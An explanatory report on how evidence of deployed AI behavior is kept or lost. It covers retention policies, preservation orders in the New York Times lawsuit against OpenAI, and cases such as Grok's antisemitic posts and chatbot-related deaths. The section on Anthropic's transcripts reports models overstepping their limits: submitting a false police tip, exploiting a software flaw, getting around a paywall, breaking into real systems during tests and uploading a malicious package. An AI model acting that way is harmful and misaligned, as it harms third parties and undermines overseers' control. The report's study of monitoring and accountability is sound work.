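# Preserving evidence of how deployed AI systems behaved when outputs can be deleted

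## What counts as evidence of AI behavior, and who can delete it

Evidence of AI behavior is any record that someone can use to establish what an AI system did. The system's outputs include the text it writes, the images it makes, the posts it publishes and the actions it takes with tools such as a web browser. People need such evidence when a chatbot or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) has harmed somebody. Researchers, journalists and regulators also need it to find out how a system behaves in ordinary use. The company that built the system and the person who used it hold most of the records, and each can usually delete what they hold.

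Suppose a man tells his doctor that a chatbot advised him to swap the salt in his food for a chemical that turned out to be poisonous. He deleted the chat months ago, and the company has since replaced the model, so it is hard to check whether the chatbot gave that advice.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per liter (the reference range ends at 7.3), and he spent three weeks in the hospital. His physicians had no access to the conversation. They guessed from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, so they queried version 3.5 themselves. Its reply included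 bromide and said that context matters, but gave no specific health warning. This makes the man's story more believable but can't establish what he read, and the physicians wrote that they would never know for certain.

### What a usable record contains

Settling a case like this would first require the man's prompt and anything he had typed earlier in the same conversation. He said he had read that bromide can replace chloride, and the physicians thought that answer was probably about other purposes, such as cleaning. The answer was reasonable if he had asked about cleaning, but dangerous if he had asked about food. The exact output is just as important, because even one sentence of warning would change how the answer should be judged. The time and the user account link the exchange to a person and place it in the order of events.

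The model version also matters, because "ChatGPT" is the name of a product and OpenAI changes the models underneath it. Companies that build on those models can request a dated version, such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", which OpenAI lists in its developer documentation. A record that includes such a name identifies the model, but if it includes only "ChatGPT", people have to guess the model from the date, as the physicians did.

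The same model can also behave differently under different instructions. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words, and users often can't see it. The developer (the company that builds and usually serves the model) may write one, and so may a deployer (an organization that uses someone else's AI system in its own work or product). Users have settings too. xAI (2025) told users of its chatbot Grok that they could instruct it to be "unhinged" and that the answers might then be offensive, so anyone who found only the answer could badly misjudge it. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the Gemini chatbot can also use a person's past chats to personalize new ones, so even a full copy of one conversation may lack something that shaped the reply.

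For agents, the record has to include tool actions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and other credentials from one session to the next. An investigator could not reconstruct this activity from the text of a single chat.

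A transcript is the full record of one interaction, with the prompts, outputs and any tool actions in order. A log is a record that a system makes automatically as it runs. It may contain the transcript, or only the time, the account and a score from a safety filter, so a company that says it "keeps logs" may not be keeping transcripts.

### Where the copies are

The user's own device may hold little evidence. According to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*, for example, files that people upload through ChatGPT's Mac app go to the cloud and not to the computer's own storage. The device does hold whatever records the user chose to make, such as a screenshot or a downloaded copy of the chat, but the user can delete these at any time.

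The main copy of a record is usually on the developer's servers. It can be lost if the user deletes the chat, the developer decides to delete it, or its retention period (the time a company keeps a record before routinely deleting it) runs out. SpaceXAI, the company now behind Grok, decided to delete customer data after a security researcher reported in July 2026 that its coding assistant, Grok Build, was copying customers' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. In one test, the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes. The chief executive, Elon Musk, promised to delete all the data that users had uploaded up to that point. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), it was unclear how customers could verify the deletion. Many customers presumably wanted their files deleted, but those files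 were also the most direct evidence of what the tool had taken and from whom.

A business that gives users access to a model may also hold a copy of the evidence. In the enterprise and education versions of ChatGPT, the customer's administrators decide how long conversations are kept, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). OpenAI warns that when an agent sends data to an outside tool, the company that runs the tool applies its own retention policy. Evidence from one agent run can therefore be spread across several companies, each with its own deletion schedule.

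Some outputs are public, such as a chatbot's answer posted on a social network. The platform holds a copy, and either the platform or the account holder can take the post down. Conversations can also become public by accident. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok's share feature had put users' conversations on the company's website, where search engines could access them, seemingly without the users' knowledge. Users can revoke a shared link, but this doesn't delete copies that other people have already made. An outside archive is a copy kept by someone other than the developer or the platform, and normally only whoever runs the archive can remove it.

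### How long developers keep records

OpenAI keeps an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it. The chat then disappears from the account at once, and the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day period for consumer use of its chatbot, Claude, while *How long do you store my organization’s data?* covers business accounts. Google deletes chats after a fixed time unless the user picks another setting.

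| Developer | Ordinary chats | Temporary, private or incognito chats | Longer periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Chats already de-identified and separated from the account; security or legal needs |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business accounts, Anthropic states | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; up to 2 years if a safety filter flags the chat; 5 years for feedback |
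| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 72 hours | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read |
| xAI (Grok, as of May 2025) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | De-identified chats; safety, security or legal needs |

Thirty days is short next to the time that harm can take to show. The man in the bromide case ate the stuff for three months. Had he deleted his chat on the first day, under OpenAI's present rule the company's copy would have been due for erasure about two months before he reached the hospital. OpenAI adds that its support staff can't restore a deleted chat. (A court order suspended these deletions for part of 2025.)

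The longer periods are of limited help because companies set them for training and for catching misuse, and those purposes affect which chats survive and in what form. De-identification removes or masks the details that point to a person, though someone may still be able to identify them. Google disconnects the chats that its outside reviewers read from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes everything. The conversation may therefore still exist, but the user has no obvious way to find it.

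Anthropic keeps the prompts and outputs of a flagged chat for up to two years and the safety filter's scores for up to seven. In the last five of those years, the records could show that a filter had flagged something but not what it was. A filter that looks for violations of the usage policy would probably not flag an innocent question about table salt, so bad advice given in reply is likely to be kept for the shortest period.

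Providers keep data sent through a programming interface (the channel by which other companies' software sends prompts to a model) on a different schedule. Anthropic automatically deletes these prompts and outputs within 30 days of receiving or generating them, with exceptions for legal duties, enforcement of its usage policy and services where the customer controls storage. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Some of its functions also need to store data to work, for periods that vary widely. For instance, Responses keeps data for at least 30 days by default, while Conversations keeps it until the customer deletes it. If a shop builds a chatbot on one of these models and someone complains about a conversation six weeks later, the shop may well have the only transcript left.

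Zero data retention is a contract setting under which the developer, with some exceptions, does not store a customer's prompts and outputs. Developers offer it to business customers they approve. OpenAI still keeps images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). A few of its functions also store data with the setting on. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety filters, and it may store content where it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse.

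In 2026 developers started to limit zero data retention for their strongest models. Since June 9 Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for what it calls Mythos-class models, including for many customers that previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Anthropic responded by putting the stored data in cloud storage that the customer controls, where automated systems scan it for signs of misuse, as described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A public beta opened in November. The alerts go to the customer and contain neither prompts nor responses, as Pogorelec reports, and Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer. OpenAI announced a similar design in August, under which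 its staff see only the category and severity of an alert.

A transcript now exists for a while in cases where the developer would previously have kept none. But the deployer holds it, and may be the defendant in a lawsuit over what the AI system did.

### Four tests of a record

The value of records as evidence depends on whether they exist, whether they are unaltered, whether the set is complete, and whether someone other than their holder can see them. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't guarantee the others, as the cases below show.

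Preserved records can be inaccessible to outsiders. In October 2025, OpenAI still held user data from April to September of that year because of a lawsuit by The New York Times. Only a small legal and security team at OpenAI could open the data, and the company said it would not give it to the newspaper or the court at that time.

Publicly visible records may be a poor sample of how an AI system behaves. Reporters at Fortune could read shared Grok chats through Google Search, and in one of them Grok explained how to make an illegal drug. That chat is good evidence that Grok sometimes gave such answers, but very weak evidence of how often, because the collection held only conversations that someone had chosen to share.

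An unaltered log may also lack the evidence someone needs. When Anthropic's staff open a conversation stored under the June 2026 rule, the company records the access in a log it describes as tamper-proof, which reviewers cannot suppress or modify. Even a perfect record of access could be no help to someone who wants to know what the model wrote, because the company normally deletes the conversation itself after 30 days.

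Finally, a complete set of records can contain altered ones. Suppose a bank stores every prompt and output in its own cloud account, holds the encryption keys, and decides who has access. Even if no files were missing, a customer suing the bank would want some proof that no employee had edited them.

Four main approaches can preserve evidence that would otherwise disappear, and all of them must comply with privacy laws that give people rights to have their data erased. Outsiders can copy public outputs into archives that neither the developer nor the platform controls. Lawmakers can require developers and deployers to keep logs from the start. Once a dispute has begun, a court or regulator can issue a preservation order, an instruction to stop deleting specified records. Developers can also publish cryptographic commitments, values that fix the content of a transcript without revealing it,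 so anyone who later sees the transcript can check whether it has changed.

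## Cases in which AI outputs disappeared or stayed out of reach

Developers and platforms have removed AI outputs after complaints. In other cases a company kept the record, but the people who needed it could not get it. The best-documented examples come from social media, web search, cars and private conversations with chatbots. In most of them, outsiders know what the system did only because someone happened to have a copy.

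### Grok's antisemitic posts on X

In July 2025, users of the social network X could question the chatbot Grok by tagging its account, and it would answer in a public post. On July 8 it posted antisemitic remarks and praised Adolf Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem," and Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." In reply to another user, it described rounding people up and putting them in camps as effective.

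xAI removed the posts. At about 7 p.m. Eastern time that day, a notice on Grok's account announced that the company was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts," in the wording that Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reproduced. xAI owned X as well as Grok. One company had therefore built the model, published its posts and taken them down, and it then investigated what had gone wrong.

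Four days later xAI apologized and said that an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot had brought discarded instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update was live for 16 hours, so it would have ended at about 3 p.m. on July 8. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quoted xAI as saying that the old code had made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including extremist ones, and that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Musk had already said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts."

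A complete record would make it possible to test whether Grok was mainly echoing the people it talked to. If it was, its worst replies should cluster under extremist posts, be rare under harmless questions, and start after 11 p.m. on July 7. The test would require every reply that Grok posted around that time, along with the posts it was replying to. Screenshots and quotations in the press aren't enough, because people tended to capture the most shocking replies.

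The nearest thing to a count is in a letter to Musk from 14 senators and two members of the House, which the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2025) published. They wrote that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour. They gave no source for the number, and the letter's only two links lead to posts about an earlier incident in May. They asked xAI detailed questions about its testing, but they didn't ask for the deleted posts or whether the company had kept them. (The European Commission did order X to keep internal records about Grok in January 2026, after the chatbot had produced sexualized images.)

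Grok's instructions are better preserved than its posts. In May 2025, the chatbot started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) recounts that xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and then put its prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. GitHub keeps the earlier versions of a file and the date of each change, so if xAI deletes a line, the history shows the deletion.

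This mattered two months later. Czopek reports that over the July 4 weekend, xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect." The company removed it late on July 8, according to a news article reposted as aggregoctt's *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, who works at an immigration nonprofit and has no connection with xAI, was among those who pointed out the change. The New York Times compared Grok's answers across the prompt changes and found that by July 11 the updates had moved them to the right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder.

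The public history was still incomplete. xAI blamed instructions from other code, and it did not promise to publish the X chatbot's new prompt until after the incident. The history can prove that the "politically incorrect" line was there when Grok posted, but not that the line caused the posts or that the public files contained everything the model received. xAI also controls the files and could in principle rewrite their history, although copies other people had already made would then no longer match.

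xAI may well have kept internal copies of the posts. But outsiders have only an incomplete set and no access to the full one, so the record fails the tests of completeness and access even if it still exists.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an undisclosed experiment from late 2024 to early 2025 in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The researchers used multiple accounts to post replies written by language models. The technology news site 404 Media counted more than 1,700 of these comments. Some included invented life stories, such as those of a rape survivor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first estimated the reader's age, gender and politics from their past posts so that the argument could be tailored to them.

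The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it was over. The moderators informed their members on April 26, 2025, and published the names of accounts involved. Reddit banned the accounts, and the comments largely disappeared from public view, though reporters and forum members had already copied some of them. The researchers had the full set because they had analyzed it for a draft paper, in which they reported that the AI comments were three to six times as successful as human ones at changing people's minds. After the outcry, they decided not to publish the paper.

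The people whose conduct was in question therefore had the most complete copy, and no one else had access to it. Reddit understandably removed the material because the comments were deceptive and members had not agreed to take part. But removing it also made it harder for the people who had argued with these accounts to see what had been done to them.

Nothing in the comments marked them as AI outputs, so even a perfect copy of the whole forum would not have shown which ones an AI had written. The moderators' list of names makes an ordinary Reddit archive usable as evidence of AI behavior, and that list exists only because the researchers came forward.

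### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google shows above its ordinary search results. Google released them to all users in the United States in May 2024. Within days people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers, such as advice to put glue on pizza to keep the cheese on. Google began removing the summaries for particular searches, so anyone who repeated one of those searches to check a screenshot might find no summary.

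In a response published on May 30, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, accepted that some of the odd answers were real, including the one about glue, and explained that the system had drawn on jokes and forum posts. But Reid wrote that many widely shared screenshots were fake, including ones that appeared to show dangerous answers about smoking during pregnancy, depression and leaving dogs in cars.

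This case fails the test of whether the record is unaltered, because almost anyone can edit a picture of a search page. Others can check a web page at its address, but Google generates an AI Overview for a search and may show something different the next time. A person with a genuine screenshot therefore has no easy way to prove it is real, and Google has no easy way to prove that a screenshot is fake without opening its own records to somebody else. Reid's statement is plausible, since some of the fakes were obvious. In less obvious cases, readers had to choose between an anonymous picture and the word of the company whose product was at issue.

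In January 2026 The Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews were giving misleading health information, including "normal" ranges for liver blood tests without the context a patient would need. Google then removed the summaries for some of the searches the newspaper had named, though slightly different wordings still produced them for a while. Google told the newspaper that it does not comment on individual removals, so the public has no list of the withdrawn summaries and no count of the people who had read them.

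### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The record in this case was data from a car. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. McGee dropped a phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

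After a serious crash, a Tesla car sends the company a package of data that could show whether Autopilot was steering and what the car's cameras and software had detected. In one lawsuit over a crash, Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have the key data. Their lawyers turned to a hacker known as "greentheonly", who knows how to read the computers in Tesla's cars. The hacker recovered the data from the car's own computer in 2024, as The Washington Post reported the following year. The car had sent the package to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then discarded its local copy. The hacker could still recover the data because deleted files often stay on a chip until something overwrites them.

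Tesla then found the package on its own servers. Its lawyers called the earlier failure to find it a mistake and denied hiding anything, though the plaintiffs disagreed. The record had existed all along, but the plaintiffs could see it only after an outsider showed that it was there.

In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, though Tesla could still appeal. The jury also heard a good deal about how Tesla had marketed Autopilot, so the verdict can't be credited to the recovered data alone. But the plaintiffs could argue from what the car had recorded. They were lucky that the computer had survived for five years and that somebody knew how to read it. People harmed by a chatbot have no such hardware to examine,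 because the conversation is on the developer's servers.

### Chat logs after a death

In several lawsuits over deaths, relatives have had to work out what a chatbot wrote to the person who died. Some relatives have found the conversations, including the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. They found months of ChatGPT conversations on his phone and quoted them in their lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI responded that the complaint used selected portions that needed more context, and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

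Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Eberson Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had fed Soelberg's delusions, including the belief that his mother was spying on him. The complaint relies on videos Soelberg had posted online, in which he scrolled through some of the chats. The estate says OpenAI has declined to hand over the full chat history. In its statement when the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings, but did not address the allegations or the missing chats.

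Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot from Character Technologies. She told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that the company was withholding some of his last messages from her as trade secrets. The company and several families, including Garcia's, agreed to settle their lawsuits in January 2026. A settlement usually ends the process by which a court could have made the company produce its records.

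A developer can have good reasons for refusing to release a dead user's chats. They may contain things the user never wanted relatives to read and private details about other people, so it would be reckless for a company to give them to anyone who asked. In the Adams case, there is the added difficulty that the estate seeking the chats is not that of the person who wrote them. These concerns are stronger reasons to have a judge or a neutral expert control access than to leave the decision to the defendant, who can read everything while the other side has only fragments.

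In the Raine case, OpenAI could object that the family's excerpts were incomplete because it had the rest. Soelberg's videos are probably open to a similar objection, since he chose what to film, and the estate can't answer it without the full transcripts.

### What Anthropic found in its own transcripts

A developer that keeps its records can find incidents that nobody has complained about. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, and left the name and contact fields empty. Bot Mutiny's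 *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of a suspect.

Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Detection had taken 72 days. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the police say they heard from Anthropic on October 7, while Anthropic says it was October 8. The department called the delay "unacceptable." Once they knew what to look for, the police found the tip in the website's records. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) notes that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them.

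Two organizations therefore held matching records, which is better evidence than any of the earlier cases offered at first. The police copy alone could not have identified the author, because the message was unsigned and read as if a person had written it. Anthropic's transcript connected it to a particular model and to the instructions the model had been given. According to the company's report, which ABC News quotes, those instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. The transcript let Anthropic see that its instructions had left this gap.

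The 72 days were longer than Anthropic's default retention period for business customers. If a business had run the same task through Anthropic's programming interface, the company would by default have deleted the prompts and outputs by about August 17, six weeks before it found the tip, unless a safety filter had flagged the exchange.

The tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic disclosed on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact." It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behavior.

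Finding incidents like these in a large store of transcripts is hard, even for the company that owns it. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. It disclosed three incidents on July 30. In August, while gathering material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed in a second pass. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

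The record of the January incident had thus been in storage for about seven months, and Anthropic noticed the gap in its search only because it was preparing to show the transcripts to somebody else. That is a decent argument for outside access, whether or not one trusts the company. The police tip came to light 19 days after Anthropic published the result of the wider search. The tip was much milder than a break-in, so it does not contradict that result, but a search for one kind of behavior can miss another.

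Keeping the transcripts also let Anthropic correct its own account. In July it had suggested that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, which is what the model had written in its reasoning. Researchers later examined the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. They restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript, which a summary or screenshot would not have allowed, and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions didn't change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its July claim had been too strong and that the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing.

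Outsiders still depend on Anthropic for most of this evidence. The company published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR wide access for an initial eight weeks, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. But in October it did not name the organizations affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. Anthropic's records exist, and METR can examine some of them, but the public has little way of checking that the published set of incidents is complete.

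### Losses that leave no case

These cases don't show how often evidence of AI behavior disappears. Each became known because something unusual happened: a chatbot praised Hitler in public, researchers confessed, a hacker got into a car's computer, or a family could find a lawyer. They involve famous companies and serious harm, which attract the attention of reporters and courts. Someone who got bad advice about a tenancy from a small firm's chatbot, and later found the chat gone, would probably give up.

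The Philadelphia tip was nearly a loss of this kind. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 30 days, the message would still be in a spam folder, and anyone who opened it would assume that a person had sent it. To count such losses, researchers would need to start from a known set of outputs and check later how many remain. They can do this at least for public posts.

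## What courts and regulators achieved by ordering records kept: OpenAI and X

A court or regulator can order a company to stop deleting evidence it still holds. The two best-documented orders about chatbots concern OpenAI and X. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers were suing it over copyright. That order led to more than a year of argument over which conversations had survived and who could read them. In January 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for the largest online platforms, ordered X to keep its internal records about Grok until the end of 2026. The order to X has received far less public scrutiny.

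### The duty to preserve in US law

A US company must keep evidence for a lawsuit even if no judge has ordered it to. The federal appeals court in New York held in 2001 that this duty starts when the company has notice that the evidence is relevant to a lawsuit, or should know that it may be relevant to a future one. The company must then suspend its routine deletion of relevant records, which lawyers call a litigation hold. The publishers suing OpenAI set out these rules in a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

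Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for electronic records. It applies if the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep the records and nobody can restore or replace them. The penalty then depends largely on the party's intent.

If the party was only careless, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice" to the other side. In 2024, for example, a New York judge barred a publisher from using any evidence derived from data it had lost. If the judge finds that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the judge may presume that the records were unfavorable to that party, or tell the jury to presume it. The opponent must show that this intent was more likely than not.

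Suppose a chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas, and the customer sues. If the company's staff forget to switch off automatic deletion and the chat is lost, the judge might stop the company from relying on related records. If a manager deletes the chat so that the customer can't use it, the judge could tell the jury to assume that the chat supported the customer's story.

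The customer could hardly prove what a deleted chat contained. In a 2019 decision that the publishers cite, a New York court held that the remaining evidence need only plausibly suggest that the lost data could have helped.

Disobeying a court order is a separate wrong under Rule 37(b). The judge can then exclude evidence or treat disputed facts as proved, and the publishers cite New York decisions that allow such penalties even when the party was only negligent. Asking for a preservation order is therefore useful even though the duty to preserve already exists, because a loss of records is easier to punish after an order.

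### From a refusal to a blanket order

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build their models. Other publishers followed, including the Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Center for Investigative Reporting. The publishers also alleged that ChatGPT repeats their articles to users. OpenAI has called this repetition "a rare bug" and accuses the Times of manipulating prompts to produce its examples. Ordinary users' conversations could help settle how rare it is, since those users weren't trying to produce evidence for a lawsuit.

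In January 2024 the newspaper's lawyers wrote to remind OpenAI to preserve its models' outputs. A year later the publishers told the court that OpenAI was still deleting some outputs, and asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, for a preservation order.

At a hearing on January 22, 2025, Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation," but she asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's lawyers objected to what they called a "carte blanche, preserve everything request" and cited users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

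Less than four months later, Wang ordered roughly what she had refused. Wang (2025), in *Order*, gave two reasons. The first was that OpenAI had still not told her whether it would set the deleted logs aside without a court order. The second was that the publishers' figures suggested the deletions were significant, while OpenAI had admitted only to deleting an unspecified "fraction" of consumer chats. From May 13 the company had to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted." This applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

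Wang's order names no exempt users. According to OpenAI's 2025 post on the newspaper's data demands, it suspended the usual deletion rules for the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and for ordinary use of the API, but not for the Enterprise and Edu versions or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI told the publishers that it does not have possession or control of the Enterprise logs. That is a normal legal ground for leaving records out, but it meant that the exemption depended on the customer's contract rather than on what the conversations might prove.

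On May 23 OpenAI told the court that the order was an "unprecedented" privacy violation that set a "dangerous precedent," according to Law360's *OpenAI* (2025). Wang had already declined to reconsider the order. In June Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, said OpenAI had to keep preserving the logs, Law360 later reported. OpenAI says its continuing duty ended on September 26, 2025, after which it went back to deleting chats on its normal schedule.

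The order was therefore in force for about four and a half months. It began more than sixteen months after the lawsuit did and could not recover anything OpenAI had already erased. The data saved under it starts in April 2025, slightly before Wang signed it, presumably because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat. Some chats deleted in April would therefore still have been on its servers in May.

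### 20 million conversations, then 88 million

The publishers still had to seek access to the saved logs through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side has to hand over relevant evidence.

According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times asked for 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million from the same period and argued that every extra record would take more computing and engineering time.

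Part of the burden came from how OpenAI stores logs. It keeps recent ones in searchable tables for about 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. Engineers have to retrieve an old conversation, decompress it and remove personal details before it can be used. Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who gave five sworn statements on the subject, estimated that removing personal details from 20 million records would alone take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of their time on it. The publishers accepted 20 million records as a first step and reserved the right to ask for more.

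OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample of 20 million conversations. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that OpenAI argued "99.99%" of them were irrelevant to the publishers' claims. By that estimate, about 2,000 would be relevant.

But measuring how often ChatGPT copies articles also requires the conversations in which it copied nothing. Two thousand examples of copying would be 0.01% of a sample of 20 million, but 20% of a sample of 10,000. The publishers also wanted to test OpenAI's defenses, including the argument that ChatGPT has substantial lawful uses. Evidence of those uses would mostly be in the conversations OpenAI called irrelevant.

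In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT user logs in de-identified form. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), the company had failed to explain how this would endanger users' privacy when a protective order already restricted access to the evidence. OpenAI (2025) replied that de-identifying so many records was technically complicated and would take until the end of the month. News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy concern "simply a pretext."

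Wang refused to reconsider. She wrote that OpenAI would not have spent time and money de-identifying the whole sample if it had never meant to hand all of it over. Either OpenAI had changed its mind, or it had done the work as a tactic or for some unexplained reason, and she wrote that neither possibility would "bode well for OpenAI."

OpenAI appealed to Stein and argued that the scale of the disclosure was "irreconcilable" with the rule that discovery must be proportionate to the needs of a case (OpenAI, 2025). Stein upheld Wang's order on January 5, 2026, as Berg (2026) reported in *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*. He thought the users' privacy interest was weaker than in the earlier wiretap decision OpenAI had relied on, because the users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of its business. He added that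 OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome kind of discovery.

Stein's reasoning is convincing for a chat that a user left in their account, but it would be less convincing for one that OpenAI held only because of Wang's preservation order, since the user had tried to stop the company from storing it.

The publishers' lawyers learned of a second, larger collection in January 2026, when they questioned Monaco under oath. Three days later they asked the court to order OpenAI to produce 78 million more conversations, which OpenAI called "non-representative" and "useless to this case." On March 9 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). That number matches the combined size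 of two collections the publishers describe, one of 78 million conversations and one of 10 million.

The date of those logs matters because a filter changes what users see, so even a perfect sample of filtered conversations would not show how often the unfiltered system copied articles. The 78 million logs survived because OpenAI had wanted them for its own work. By the publishers' account, it had assembled them by June 2023, months before the lawsuit and nearly two years before the preservation order.

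### What the publishers allege

The parties were already arguing over sanctions in January 2026, and in March Wang postponed a decision. On July 9 the publishers filed the full motion. Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the Daily News, accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). This is one side's account, and many of the key numbers are redacted in the public copy of the motion.

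The publishers allege that after the Times sued, OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer chats on at least 24 occasions, making them unsearchable. They also allege that it destroyed nearly all its API logs, along with billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or that took place with history turned off.

Adding these figures together would be a mistake, because compression makes a record harder to search but does not destroy it. The plan for sampling 20 million conversations involved retrieving them from storage and decompressing them. Rule 37(e) applies to lost information, so the publishers have a stronger case on the deletions, which OpenAI has said it cannot reverse.

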